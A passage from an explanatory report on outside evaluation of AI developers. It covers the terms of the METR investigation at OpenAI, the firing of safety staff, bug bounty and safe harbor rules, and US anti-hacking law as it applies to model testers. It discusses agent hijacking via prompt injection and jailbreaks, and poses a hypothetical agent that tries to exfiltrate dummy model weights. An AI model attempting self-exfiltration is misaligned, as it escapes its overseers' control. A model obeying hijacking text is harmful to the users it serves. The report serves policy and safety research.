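Critics objected to the word "independent" in the title. OpenAI had a say in the questions, supplied all the data, could redact the result, and could choose not to invite the same people after the next incident. An air accident investigator, by contrast, doesn't need the airline's permission to ask a question. In a letter of September 9, Senator Blumenthal told OpenAI that, according to new reporting and research, it "may have limited an independent audit of the incident" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

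The three investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they were "consciously aware" they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when they asked.

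The agreement gave OpenAI a very broad right to redact the report but included a useful check on it. A statement at the top of the report indicates whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not mention. According to the statement, it did not. Readers who trust the investigators therefore have some protection against a report that omits the worst findings, even if they don't know what OpenAI removed.

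The limits on scope are a bigger problem, because no redaction statement can cover what the investigators were not allowed to look into. Readers of the report can learn a lot about how the agents behaved during one week in July, but not whether OpenAI had other incidents like it. The investigators' answers to the seven questions seem reasonably independent, though the choice of questions was less independent.

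On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data, and OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because assembling the rest would take too long. Less than two weeks later, it provided much of what they had wanted. This suggests OpenAI was willing to improve the investigation once it could see the gaps. But the investigators had no right to the additional data, and another developer might have held them to two days instead of allowing extra visits.

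### Terms for longer assessments

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to become routine, and they compare options for each of the main terms. The terms they recommend differ a good deal from those of both a penetration test and the OpenAI investigation.

| Term | Penetration test under NIST's template | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Recommendation by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
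| Access | Listed systems, by agreed methods | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | The same access as employees doing similar work |
| Duration | Agreed dates and hours | Six days, of which two were planned | Continuous |
| Confidentiality | Rules for storing, sending and removing data | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Company devices, limits on copies, rules for notes |
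| Payment | Normally a fee from the client | No fee, about $400,000 in free model use | Nothing that depends on the findings |
| Final report | Delivered to the client | Public, after OpenAI's redactions | Public at least quarterly, with narrow redactions |

#### Access and confidentiality

Charnock and colleagues think most assessments need evidence from infrastructure, staff and documents. A document may describe a safeguard that works differently in practice, and an interview may reveal a problem nobody wrote down. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer grant requests for relevant information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. Under NIST's template, by contrast, a penetration tester may touch only what is on the list. That restriction is sensible when a test might bring down a hospital's network, but an evaluator looking for unknown problems can't list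 in advance everything worth seeing.

Developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets, perhaps just by overhearing a conversation. The paper suggests company-managed laptops, background checks, activity logs and limits on what evaluators can take away. These measures can make an on-site visit safer than remote access, where someone might steal the evaluator's login details. They also give the developer a lot of control over the evaluator's notes. At OpenAI, for instance, the investigators began their draft on site, and OpenAI sent it to their outside accounts the next morning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misused this arrangement, but an agreement should settle who may read unfinished notes.

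#### Duration and timing

A fixed period is easy to plan for, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. With a flexible period, they continue until they have answered the agreed questions, perhaps up to a time limit. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because developers change their models and internal systems so often that a finding can soon be out of date. They point to American nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident inspectors, and to the largest American banks, where examiners are permanently on site.

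Few organizations can do this work, and assigning evaluators to one company prevents them from testing another's models. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. The paper suggests rotating evaluators or having colleagues outside the company review the findings. Rotation would use even more of the available evaluators.

If evaluators aren't present continuously, a developer that chooses the dates of their visits may invite them when it expects good results. A regular schedule avoids this but gives the developer time to prepare. Surprise visits are hard to arrange if each evaluator needs vetting and a company laptop. A reasonable compromise is a regular schedule with extra visits after serious incidents, although evaluators then rely on the developer to report those incidents.

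#### Payment and other ties

A penetration tester can usually take a client's money without much controversy, because the client wants the findings for its own use. An AI evaluator also has to convince people outside the company, who may reasonably distrust an evaluator that depends on the company for future contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has endorsed embedded assessments, addresses this in its minimum conditions. As Charnock and colleagues summarize them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and refuse payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome.

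The OpenAI investigation does fairly well on payment, since the investigators used the free model access for the investigation itself. It does less well on editorial control. The investigators wrote the report and drew their own conclusions, but OpenAI could remove any non-public fact that supported those conclusions.

Refusing a fee doesn't remove every incentive either. METR still needs the companies' cooperation, and an individual evaluator may hope for a job at one of them. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. AI evaluators could accept a similar waiting period, though it would make recruitment harder in a small field where many qualified people have already worked for a developer. For that reason, Charnock and colleagues would rather manage conflicts of interest than ban everyone who has one.

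#### Legal protection

The signed rules of engagement protect a penetration tester who stays within scope. For AI evaluators, Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a legal safe harbor into the agreement. Without this protection, an evaluator may avoid a risky test or soften a conclusion. But the safe harbor binds only the developer, so it would not have helped the Coalfire testers, whose accuser was not their client.

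Courts can also demand an evaluator's records. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A developer may therefore fear that a frank internal finding will become evidence against it. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment. It should also preserve any right the evaluator has to report wrongdoing to the authorities, because a confidentiality clause might otherwise deter people from using it.

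#### Control of the final report

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure: none, a bare statement that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. The bare statement might be the worst for the public, since readers may assume from it that the developer passed.

The paper favors detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each draft first and could ask for corrections and narrow redactions, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. The evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions, much as METR did in August. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it accepts, with a timetable, and explain why it rejects any others.

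One option in the paper is an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. However, if companies used the clause mainly on bad results, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. Readers could treat a blocked report as a warning sign, but they wouldn't know what the evaluator had found. The recommendations are therefore right to leave the clause out.

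#### Escalation

A published report may come too late for an urgent problem, and a developer may ignore a private one. The paper's first option is to have no formal procedure for reporting such problems. The second is for the evaluator to report to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If that person does not act, the evaluator could go to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency.

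For now, Charnock and colleagues recommend the steps inside the company and see reporting to government as a later addition, because developers might refuse voluntary assessments that could lead straight to a regulator. This is probably realistic, but it leaves a gap in the cases that matter most, because a board can overrule a safety officer but may have the same commercial reasons as management to play down a problem. The paper also doesn't specify how serious a finding must be before the evaluator can bypass management. A penetration test has an emergency contact number and conditions for stopping, and an AI agreement could at least include those, whether or not it provides for reporting to regulators.

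### What the company chiefs have promised

After METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI, the heads of both companies promised to do more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. They would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signaled general support, which is a much weaker commitment.

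Amodei also proposed limits on what Anthropic could redact. It could remove material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it looked bad. This is narrower than OpenAI's right in August to remove anything non-public. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because most of the redactions METR explains protected OpenAI's intellectual property, and a company could call much of the same material commercially sensitive. The rule would work better if the evaluator could challenge that label.

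*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. On November 16, OpenAI announced its pilot with Apollo Research, METR and two other organizations. Apollo Research plans to spend four months on it, far longer than the six days in the summer, but NPR's report on the announcement suggests the access falls well short of an employee's. METR's three weeks at Anthropic came before Amodei's promise, so they can't count as keeping it.

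### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also relies on the company's employees to answer questions and find data, and those employees need to know how much they may share. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

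OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, but it did not publish the details or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

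The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' joint letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and that she had asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it.

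In their October 8 letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations and the three have an interest in their own version. In Korbak's case, both sides could be partly right, because a technical contact could do his job in good faith and still break an information policy if nobody had worked out in advance how the policy applied to that job. Penetration tests deal with this by naming the contacts and setting rules for the data. An agreement with an AI evaluator could also list what the contacts may hand over and who decides in doubtful cases, and protect employees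 who follow those rules. The safe harbor and whistleblower protections that Charnock and colleagues propose are for evaluators, so they wouldn't cover someone in Korbak's position.

Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, staff may become more guarded with evaluators, and a right to interview employees is less useful if they are afraid to answer. OpenAI has at least not dropped METR. It named METR for the pilot in its November 16 announcement, more than six weeks after the dismissals became public.

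## What do developers' own rules allow an uninvited tester to do?

A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account has no agreement with the developer beyond the contract that every customer accepts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that anyone who breaks the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, also breaks the terms of service. The developer can then close the account or go to court. Usage policies generally forbid prompts that draw out various kinds of harmful output. A safety researcher may well type the same prompt as a criminal, and both would then be in breach.

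Testing ordinary software for flaws looks much like attacking it, so security researchers faced this problem long before AI testers did. Many software companies responded by adding a safe harbor to their rules, and some AI developers have done the same. A tester of dangerous autonomous behavior needs to know whether the safe harbor covers the model's behavior or only the software around it, and whether it protects them from account suspension as well as legal action.

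### How a safe harbor clause works

A company puts the clause in its bounty rules or in its vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report flaws whether or not there is a reward. The clause declares that research within the rules is authorized, because whether someone has broken computer crime law often depends on whether they had permission. It also waives any terms of service that forbid such research, since the company could otherwise sue for breach of contract. Finally, the company promises not to sue the researcher or report them to the authorities.

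The company can make these promises only for itself. If the test reaches someone else's server, its owner can still sue or call the police, much as the Iowa sheriff could ignore the state's letter.

HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for other organizations, introduced the Gold Standard Safe Harbor in 2022 so that its customers would not each have to draft their own safe harbor. It protects "Good Faith Security Research", which HackerOne defines by three conditions. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

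HackerOne also advises companies on how to apply the clause. Protection should start when the research begins, not when the researcher submits a report. The company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and if the two sides can't agree, they should look to common practice in the field. The company also may not withdraw the protection afterwards. This advice is on a help page but not in HackerOne's short statement for AI systems, so a researcher might find it hard to enforce in a dispute.

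The 2022 definition fits AI testing poorly because it requires a "security flaw or vulnerability". If an agent tries to copy its weights while doing routine work, nobody has broken in and the software may have run as its programmers intended.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a second statement, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which a company can adopt with or without the first. It is about a page long, and nearly every clause affects the kind of test this field needs.

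HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* uses a much broader definition. It covers researchers who access or merely use an AI system to look for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", and an unprompted escape attempt is an unintended outcome. The definition also drops the word "solely", which may help an academic who wants a publication as well as a safer model.

The research must still avoid harm, and its results must serve mainly to make the AI system or its users safer. That last condition doesn't quite fit replication studies such as Palisade's, which mainly help people who defend web servers. A reasonable company would probably count such work as promoting the safety of the AI system, but a researcher might want to ask first. Under the statement, researchers should contact the company about doubtful cases before they start.

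The promise applies to research on a system the company owns or controls, and only if the researcher reports it while the program is active. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, but a tester who runs an agent 200 times and sees no escape attempt may not think there is anything to report. A careful tester should probably send in the null result anyway.

The company then makes three commitments. It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or acceptable use rules that would interfere with it. It won't sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing the system's technological protections, which for a language model could include the filters that block dangerous requests. If someone else sues, the company will make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information, though the party suing can ignore this statement.

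The statement also gives examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith, such as withholding findings until somebody pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, duplicating an AI system to build a competing product, or exfiltrating sensitive data. Model weights are among the most sensitive data a developer has, so anyone studying self-exfiltration in a closed model would be safer planting dummy files and making sure the agent can't reach real ones.

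The statement doesn't mention accounts. Its exemption from the terms of service helps a little, because a company that has waived a rule can hardly cite it as grounds for a ban. But many terms let a developer close an account without giving a reason, as Longpre and colleagues point out. Automated filters that flag the researcher's prompts also don't account for the waiver. A company could therefore end the research by closing the account without breaking any promise in the statement.

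### Which developers have adopted it?

New programs on HackerOne's platform get the 2022 safe harbor by default, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. A customer that opts in gets a badge on its page, but the scope of its bounty program doesn't change. It could therefore display the badge while its bounty still excludes everything its models do.

HackerOne's launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a user of HackerOne's services, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research, and that neither company responded to a request for comment.

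Anthropic still had its own clause in the bounty rules it published on HackerOne on May 7, 2026. Anthropic promises not to take legal action if a researcher has acted in good faith "in our sole determination", but HackerOne advises companies not to reserve that judgment for themselves. HackerOne's record of the rules leaves the entries for both standard safe harbors blank, which may mean that Anthropic has adopted neither or that nobody filled them in. OpenAI runs its public bounties on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, so the lack of a HackerOne badge is little evidence of its position.

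### What the bounty programs cover

OpenAI comes closest to inviting this kind of research. On March 25, 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One category is hijacking, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. Another category covers any other potentially harmful action by OpenAI's agent products, if the report shows "plausible and material harm". OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

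The program pays up to $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible problems, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. DIGIT reported from Bugcrowd's figures that the program paid two rewards, averaging $500, in its first few days.

SecurityWeek adds that the program follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions. Under those rules as of July 2024, OpenAI did not pay for model safety issues but, unusually, extended its legal safe harbor to "model issues research" that followed the policy. If OpenAI has kept that provision, a tester can have legal protection for work that earns no reward. OpenAI's general disclosure page contains no legal promise of its own and sends researchers to the bounty rules.

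Anthropic handles security and model safety separately. Its security bounty covers infrastructure and code, and the rules ask people to email reports about jailbreaks and other model problems to a separate address. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" among its exclusions. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Anthropic says in the same policy that it welcomes reports of safety issues, but its promise not to sue covers only research that follows the policy, so it does not cover adversarial testing of the models.

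A second program, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, does pay for model findings, but only for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past its filters on a wide range of questions about biological threats. It offers up to $35,000 for one. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI (2026) has a similar private program, which also requires a non-disclosure agreement and since July has paid $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological risks.

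Google started a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) are out of scope. Google asks users to report these through the feedback functions in its products instead. Theft of a model's parameters is in scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum, presumably because it counts bonuses.

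| Program | Scope | Top reward | Confidentiality | Legal promise | Account protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other harmful agent actions; no jailbreaks | $7,500 | Until OpenAI authorizes release, with a 90-day target (2024 rules) | Safe harbor includes research on model issues (2024 rules) | None announced |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None announced | None announced |
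| Anthropic security bounty | Infrastructure and code; no model content | Varies by finding | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | No legal action if Anthropic alone finds good faith | None in the rules |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | None in the program description | Separate model access for authorized testing |
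| Google AI bounty | Security and abuse flaws, including theft of parameters; no alignment issues | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Reasonable notice before disclosure | None announced for model behavior | None announced |

Meta's position is known mainly from 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found that it had a bounty and a safe harbor for security research only. Meta, again, had sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Its models at that time were open-weight, like the Qwen models of the Chinese developer Alibaba, so a tester who runs them locally has no account to lose. But the license still applies, and it can contain terms a tester wouldn't expect. The Llama 2 license, for example, ended a user's rights if the model's output became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

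The rewards also suggest what developers prioritize. OpenAI pays more than six times as much for a universal biology jailbreak as for the worst harmful action by an agent, and none of the five programs offers a reward specifically for self-exfiltration or autonomous replication.

### One finding under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary paid account connects a closed model to a home-made harness and gives the resulting agent a routine programming task in a sandbox. The sandbox contains a folder of dummy files labeled as the model's weights. In 3 of 100 runs, the agent tries to send the folder to an outside address, and the sandbox blocks the attempt.

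OpenAI's 2024 safe harbor would probably cover the test, if it is still in force and the researcher follows the other rules. The finding is less likely to qualify for a reward. The safety bounty covers harmful actions by an "agentic OpenAI product", and a home-made harness isn't one, even if it runs an OpenAI model. The finding would have a better chance if the same thing had happened in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researcher would still have to show material harm, which is difficult when the files were fake and never left the sandbox. A rate of 3% is also far from "consistently reproducible", although the 50% threshold applies only to hijacking.

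At Anthropic, the test falls under the exclusion for adversarial testing, so the researcher can't count on the safe harbor. The finding earns nothing from either bounty, because it is neither a flaw in Anthropic's infrastructure nor a biology jailbreak. The researcher can email it to Anthropic and hope for a reply. But a small change in the facts would change the answer. Anthropic's security bounty accepts ways of getting around the step at which its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission to run a command. If the agent copied the files without asking when it should have asked, the researcher could report a permission flaw and leave the model's motives out of it. (Anthropic warned in May that it would probably close many such reports as duplicates, since it was already working on a general fix.)

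Google treats a finding of dangerous autonomous behavior as an alignment issue, which is outside the scope of its bug bounty program, but the test itself may still be allowed. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) points out that Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Many usage policies offer less, but a researcher can't be sure in advance that Google will consider a given test scientific.

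If the files had been the real weights, all three companies would be interested. Google lists the theft of parameters as in scope, OpenAI pays for reports of flaws that expose its proprietary information, and Anthropic would have a serious security flaw in its infrastructure. But the researcher would also face much greater legal risk. Anthropic's rules forbid researchers to download or keep any data they find, and OpenAI's 2024 rules required them to stop testing at once, report the problem and delete every copy. If an agent has already sent the weights to an outside server, deleting every copy may be impossible.

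Any of the three developers could close the tester's account. None of their programs includes a published promise to keep a good-faith tester's account open, and a developer's monitoring should detect attempts to move weights. OpenAI's safety bounty does pay for ways to evade an account suspension, but a researcher who earned that reward would still have no guarantee against being suspended.

### Why developers leave model behavior out

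The companies have practical reasons for these exclusions, though the exclusions can also look like an effort to avoid embarrassing results. Google has explained its reasons in the most detail. Brown and Jaycox, who worked at Google as a security engineer and a policy counsel, wrote that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. A bounty normally pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same bug. Any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so the company could keep paying forever without making the model safe.

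Reports can also be hard to reproduce. When staff can't reproduce a reported behavior, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behavior occurs about once in a hundred tries. Checking a single report can therefore take a lot of work, and the number of reports is growing. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes how invalid AI-written submissions overwhelmed the reviewers of another Google program, which then stopped accepting product vulnerability reports.

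OpenAI objected in 2024 that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session works for a chatbot that produces rude text, but much less well for an agent, which can send data or run commands on other people's machines. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its March program pays for reports of harmful agent actions but still rejects ordinary jailbreaks.

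A high reproduction rate is also a poor test of whether an unprompted behavior matters. Requiring one makes some sense for hijacking, where the company wants to know if an attacker has a dependable method. But an agent that misbehaves on its own in 2% of runs will do so about 20,000 times in a million customer runs. For such findings, a program could ask for a minimum number of runs, complete logs and a comparison condition, and pay according to the rate and severity.

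The biology bounties suggest that developers could also pay outsiders to test for dangerous autonomous behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay large sums for one type of jailbreak, even though jailbreaks are supposed to be impossible to count or compare. Both companies make this workable by fixing the challenge beforehand. Anthropic, for example, gives accepted researchers a set of harmful questions and grades the answers with an internal rubric. A bounty for autonomous behavior could similarly specify a standard sandbox, a list of forbidden actions and a required number of runs. It would miss behaviors that nobody had thought to list, and researchers would learn to build setups that provoke the listed ones. Even so, it would give outsiders a paid and clearly authorized way to do at least part of this work.

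### The 2024 study and its two safe harbors

The best-known survey of these rules is more than two years old. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere as they stood in early 2024. Most of the safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Cohere and OpenAI were partial exceptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that Cohere permitted "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to model research after reading a draft of the group's safe harbor proposal.

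"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It describes only one case in detail, to protect the other researchers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he showed that it could reproduce copyrighted images. The company gave him no warning or explanation, and unrefunded subscriptions can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars. The paper found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

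The study doesn't show how common suspensions were. Its account of researchers' experiences came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do such research. The authors acknowledge that this left out anyone the rules had scared off. Those people would be the best evidence that the rules do harm. The authors also thought that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly, so the fear of a ban may have been greater than the risk.

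They proposed two commitments. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorized, bring no claim against researchers for bypassing its technical protections, waive conflicting terms, and speak up for researchers sued by others. In return, researchers would follow the standard rules of security work, including confidentiality for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of whether research was done in good faith.

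The second proposal, called a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research merely because it went against the company's interests. It would also run a researcher access program with independent and timely review, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate researchers it had penalized by mistake.

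One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer this well for the legal promise. Protection depends on what the person actually did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a false claim gains a criminal nothing. This works less well for suspending accounts, because a developer that sees an apparent attack in progress has to decide quickly, with little evidence. Longpre and colleagues suggest either that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or that an appeals process corrects mistakes later. Advance approval would give another institution control over who can do the research, and an appeal helps only after the work has stopped.

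Since then, the legal proposal has had much more success than the account proposal. HackerOne's 2026 statement includes counterparts to all four legal commitments but to none of the account commitments. OpenAI now pays for some findings about agents, which none of its rules provided for in 2024. Anthropic has added a bounty for jailbreaks and given its participants a separate version of the model to attack, but it has kept the "sole discretion" wording that the study criticized. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that few companies actively protected outside research. Developers have also widened access for people they choose. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), for example, describes a program that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer safeguards. Such programs don't help testers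 who haven't applied or whom the company has turned down.

### A closed account in October 2026

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse", according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The researcher, known online as @log4j, had been using OpenAI's service to help reverse engineer his own Samsung television, or work out how its software functions without the source code. He had published some of this work two days earlier. He said he had never used the service to look for malicious vulnerabilities or write attack code. He lost about $500 in credit along with the account.

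After the case drew a lot of criticism online, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied on October 26 that most such blocks were accidents, because the boundary is hard to draw, and that reverse engineering had never been prohibited in Codex. On November 3, eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored the account and apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. OpenAI did not mention reverse engineering or any policy change in the email.

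Neither HackerOne's statement nor the 2024 account safe harbor would have covered @log4j, because both apply to research on the developer's own systems and he was studying a television. But the mistake matters for model testing, because a tester who asks an agent to break into a dummy server and install a copy of a model there produces traffic that looks far more like a crime than the analysis of a TV does. The public outcry may have sped up the apology, and a graduate student with few followers couldn't count on a similar outcry.

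Anthropic requires participants in its security bounty to register with a HackerOne email address and include their HackerOne name in every request they send. At little cost, a developer could extend this system to people who test its models. If a registered tester's account is flagged, an employee should review it and give the tester a chance to explain before closing it. The developer should still monitor registered accounts, because criminals could register too.

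## What does the law protect if the developer has not agreed?

A tester who has no promise from the developer must rely on general law, which legislators wrote mostly to stop theft and piracy. In the United States, typing forbidden prompts into a paid account is probably not a crime by itself, though lawyers still disagree about some kinds of prompt. The developer can sue for breach of contract either way. The law is much harsher on a tester whose agent gets into someone else's server.

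### Is it hacking to break the terms of service?

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It covers every computer connected to the internet, including the servers that run closed models. Penalties go up to ten years in prison, and a victim can also sue, generally if the loss is at least $5,000.

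For years, courts disagreed about whether using a valid login for a forbidden purpose broke this law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) settled most of that question. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for a man who was to pay him about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. Van Buren used his own login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

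The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction. It described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it such as a folder. Van Buren could enter the database, so his bad motive didn't matter. The majority added that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people, such as employees who read the news on a work computer.

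This answer is less clear than it sounds for a tester who logs in normally and breaks a usage policy, because the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether only technology can close a gate or a contract or policy can too. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, found this puzzling, since the case was about whether a policy mattered. Kerr, a law professor whose brief the footnote cites, thinks the Court left it to lower courts to tell real barriers from "speed bumps". Another footnote suggests that real barriers check who the user is, as a password does. Kerr prefers that test and reads the decision to mean that breaking terms of service is not a crime under the Act.

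An earlier ruling, cited in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), supports the same conclusion. The court found that academics who planned to break consumer websites' terms for their research would not be criminally liable under the CFAA.

### Is a model's refusal a closed gate?

A tester might find a prompt that gets a closed model to agree to attack a dummy server after it first refused. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that this is access without authorization, because the tester has deliberately got around code that determines what the model may produce. Kilovaty compares it to SQL injection, an attack that tricks a database into revealing or changing restricted records. On this view, the model's answer counts as information obtained from the computer, even if it didn't exist until the tester asked for it. Kilovaty accepts that it is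 hard to say how effective a filter must be to count as a real barrier.

The database comparison seems weak for most tests of behavior. SQL injection reaches records the user had no right to see, whereas a jailbroken model usually writes something new for a customer who was allowed to send it prompts. A refusal also depends on what the user typed, not who the user is, so it would be a speed bump under the authentication test. The comparison works better for prompts that extract private information the developer has stored, such as another customer's data or the model's hidden standing instructions.

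Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, see a reasonable case that even good-faith testing of this kind violates the Act, but they think the uncertainty after *Van Buren* leaves room for narrower readings. A lot depends on how a court understands the inside of a language model. Someone exceeds authorized access only by entering an "area" that is closed to them, and it isn't obvious what the areas of a language model are.

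They also point out that in 2024 OpenAI told a federal court the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's copyright claim, not suing it for hacking, so the remark doesn't show what a court would decide. A researcher could still reasonably find it worrying.

A tester's legal position gets worse once the developer has closed their account, because opening a second one then looks more like unauthorized access than a breach of the terms of service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The decision predates *Van Buren*, and a court might rule differently now, but it is a good reason to appeal a suspension instead of evading it.

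### Damage and other people's computers

One part of the CFAA forbids sending a program or command that intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorization, whether or not the sender bypassed a gate. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that many attacks on AI may involve no unauthorized access but could still fall under this provision, because "damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. An agent that deletes a developer's logs or overloads a server could cause damage in this sense.

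This provision applies only if the tester intended the damage, so an accident should fall outside it. But two neighboring provisions cover damage that results from intentional unauthorized access, even if no one intended the damage.

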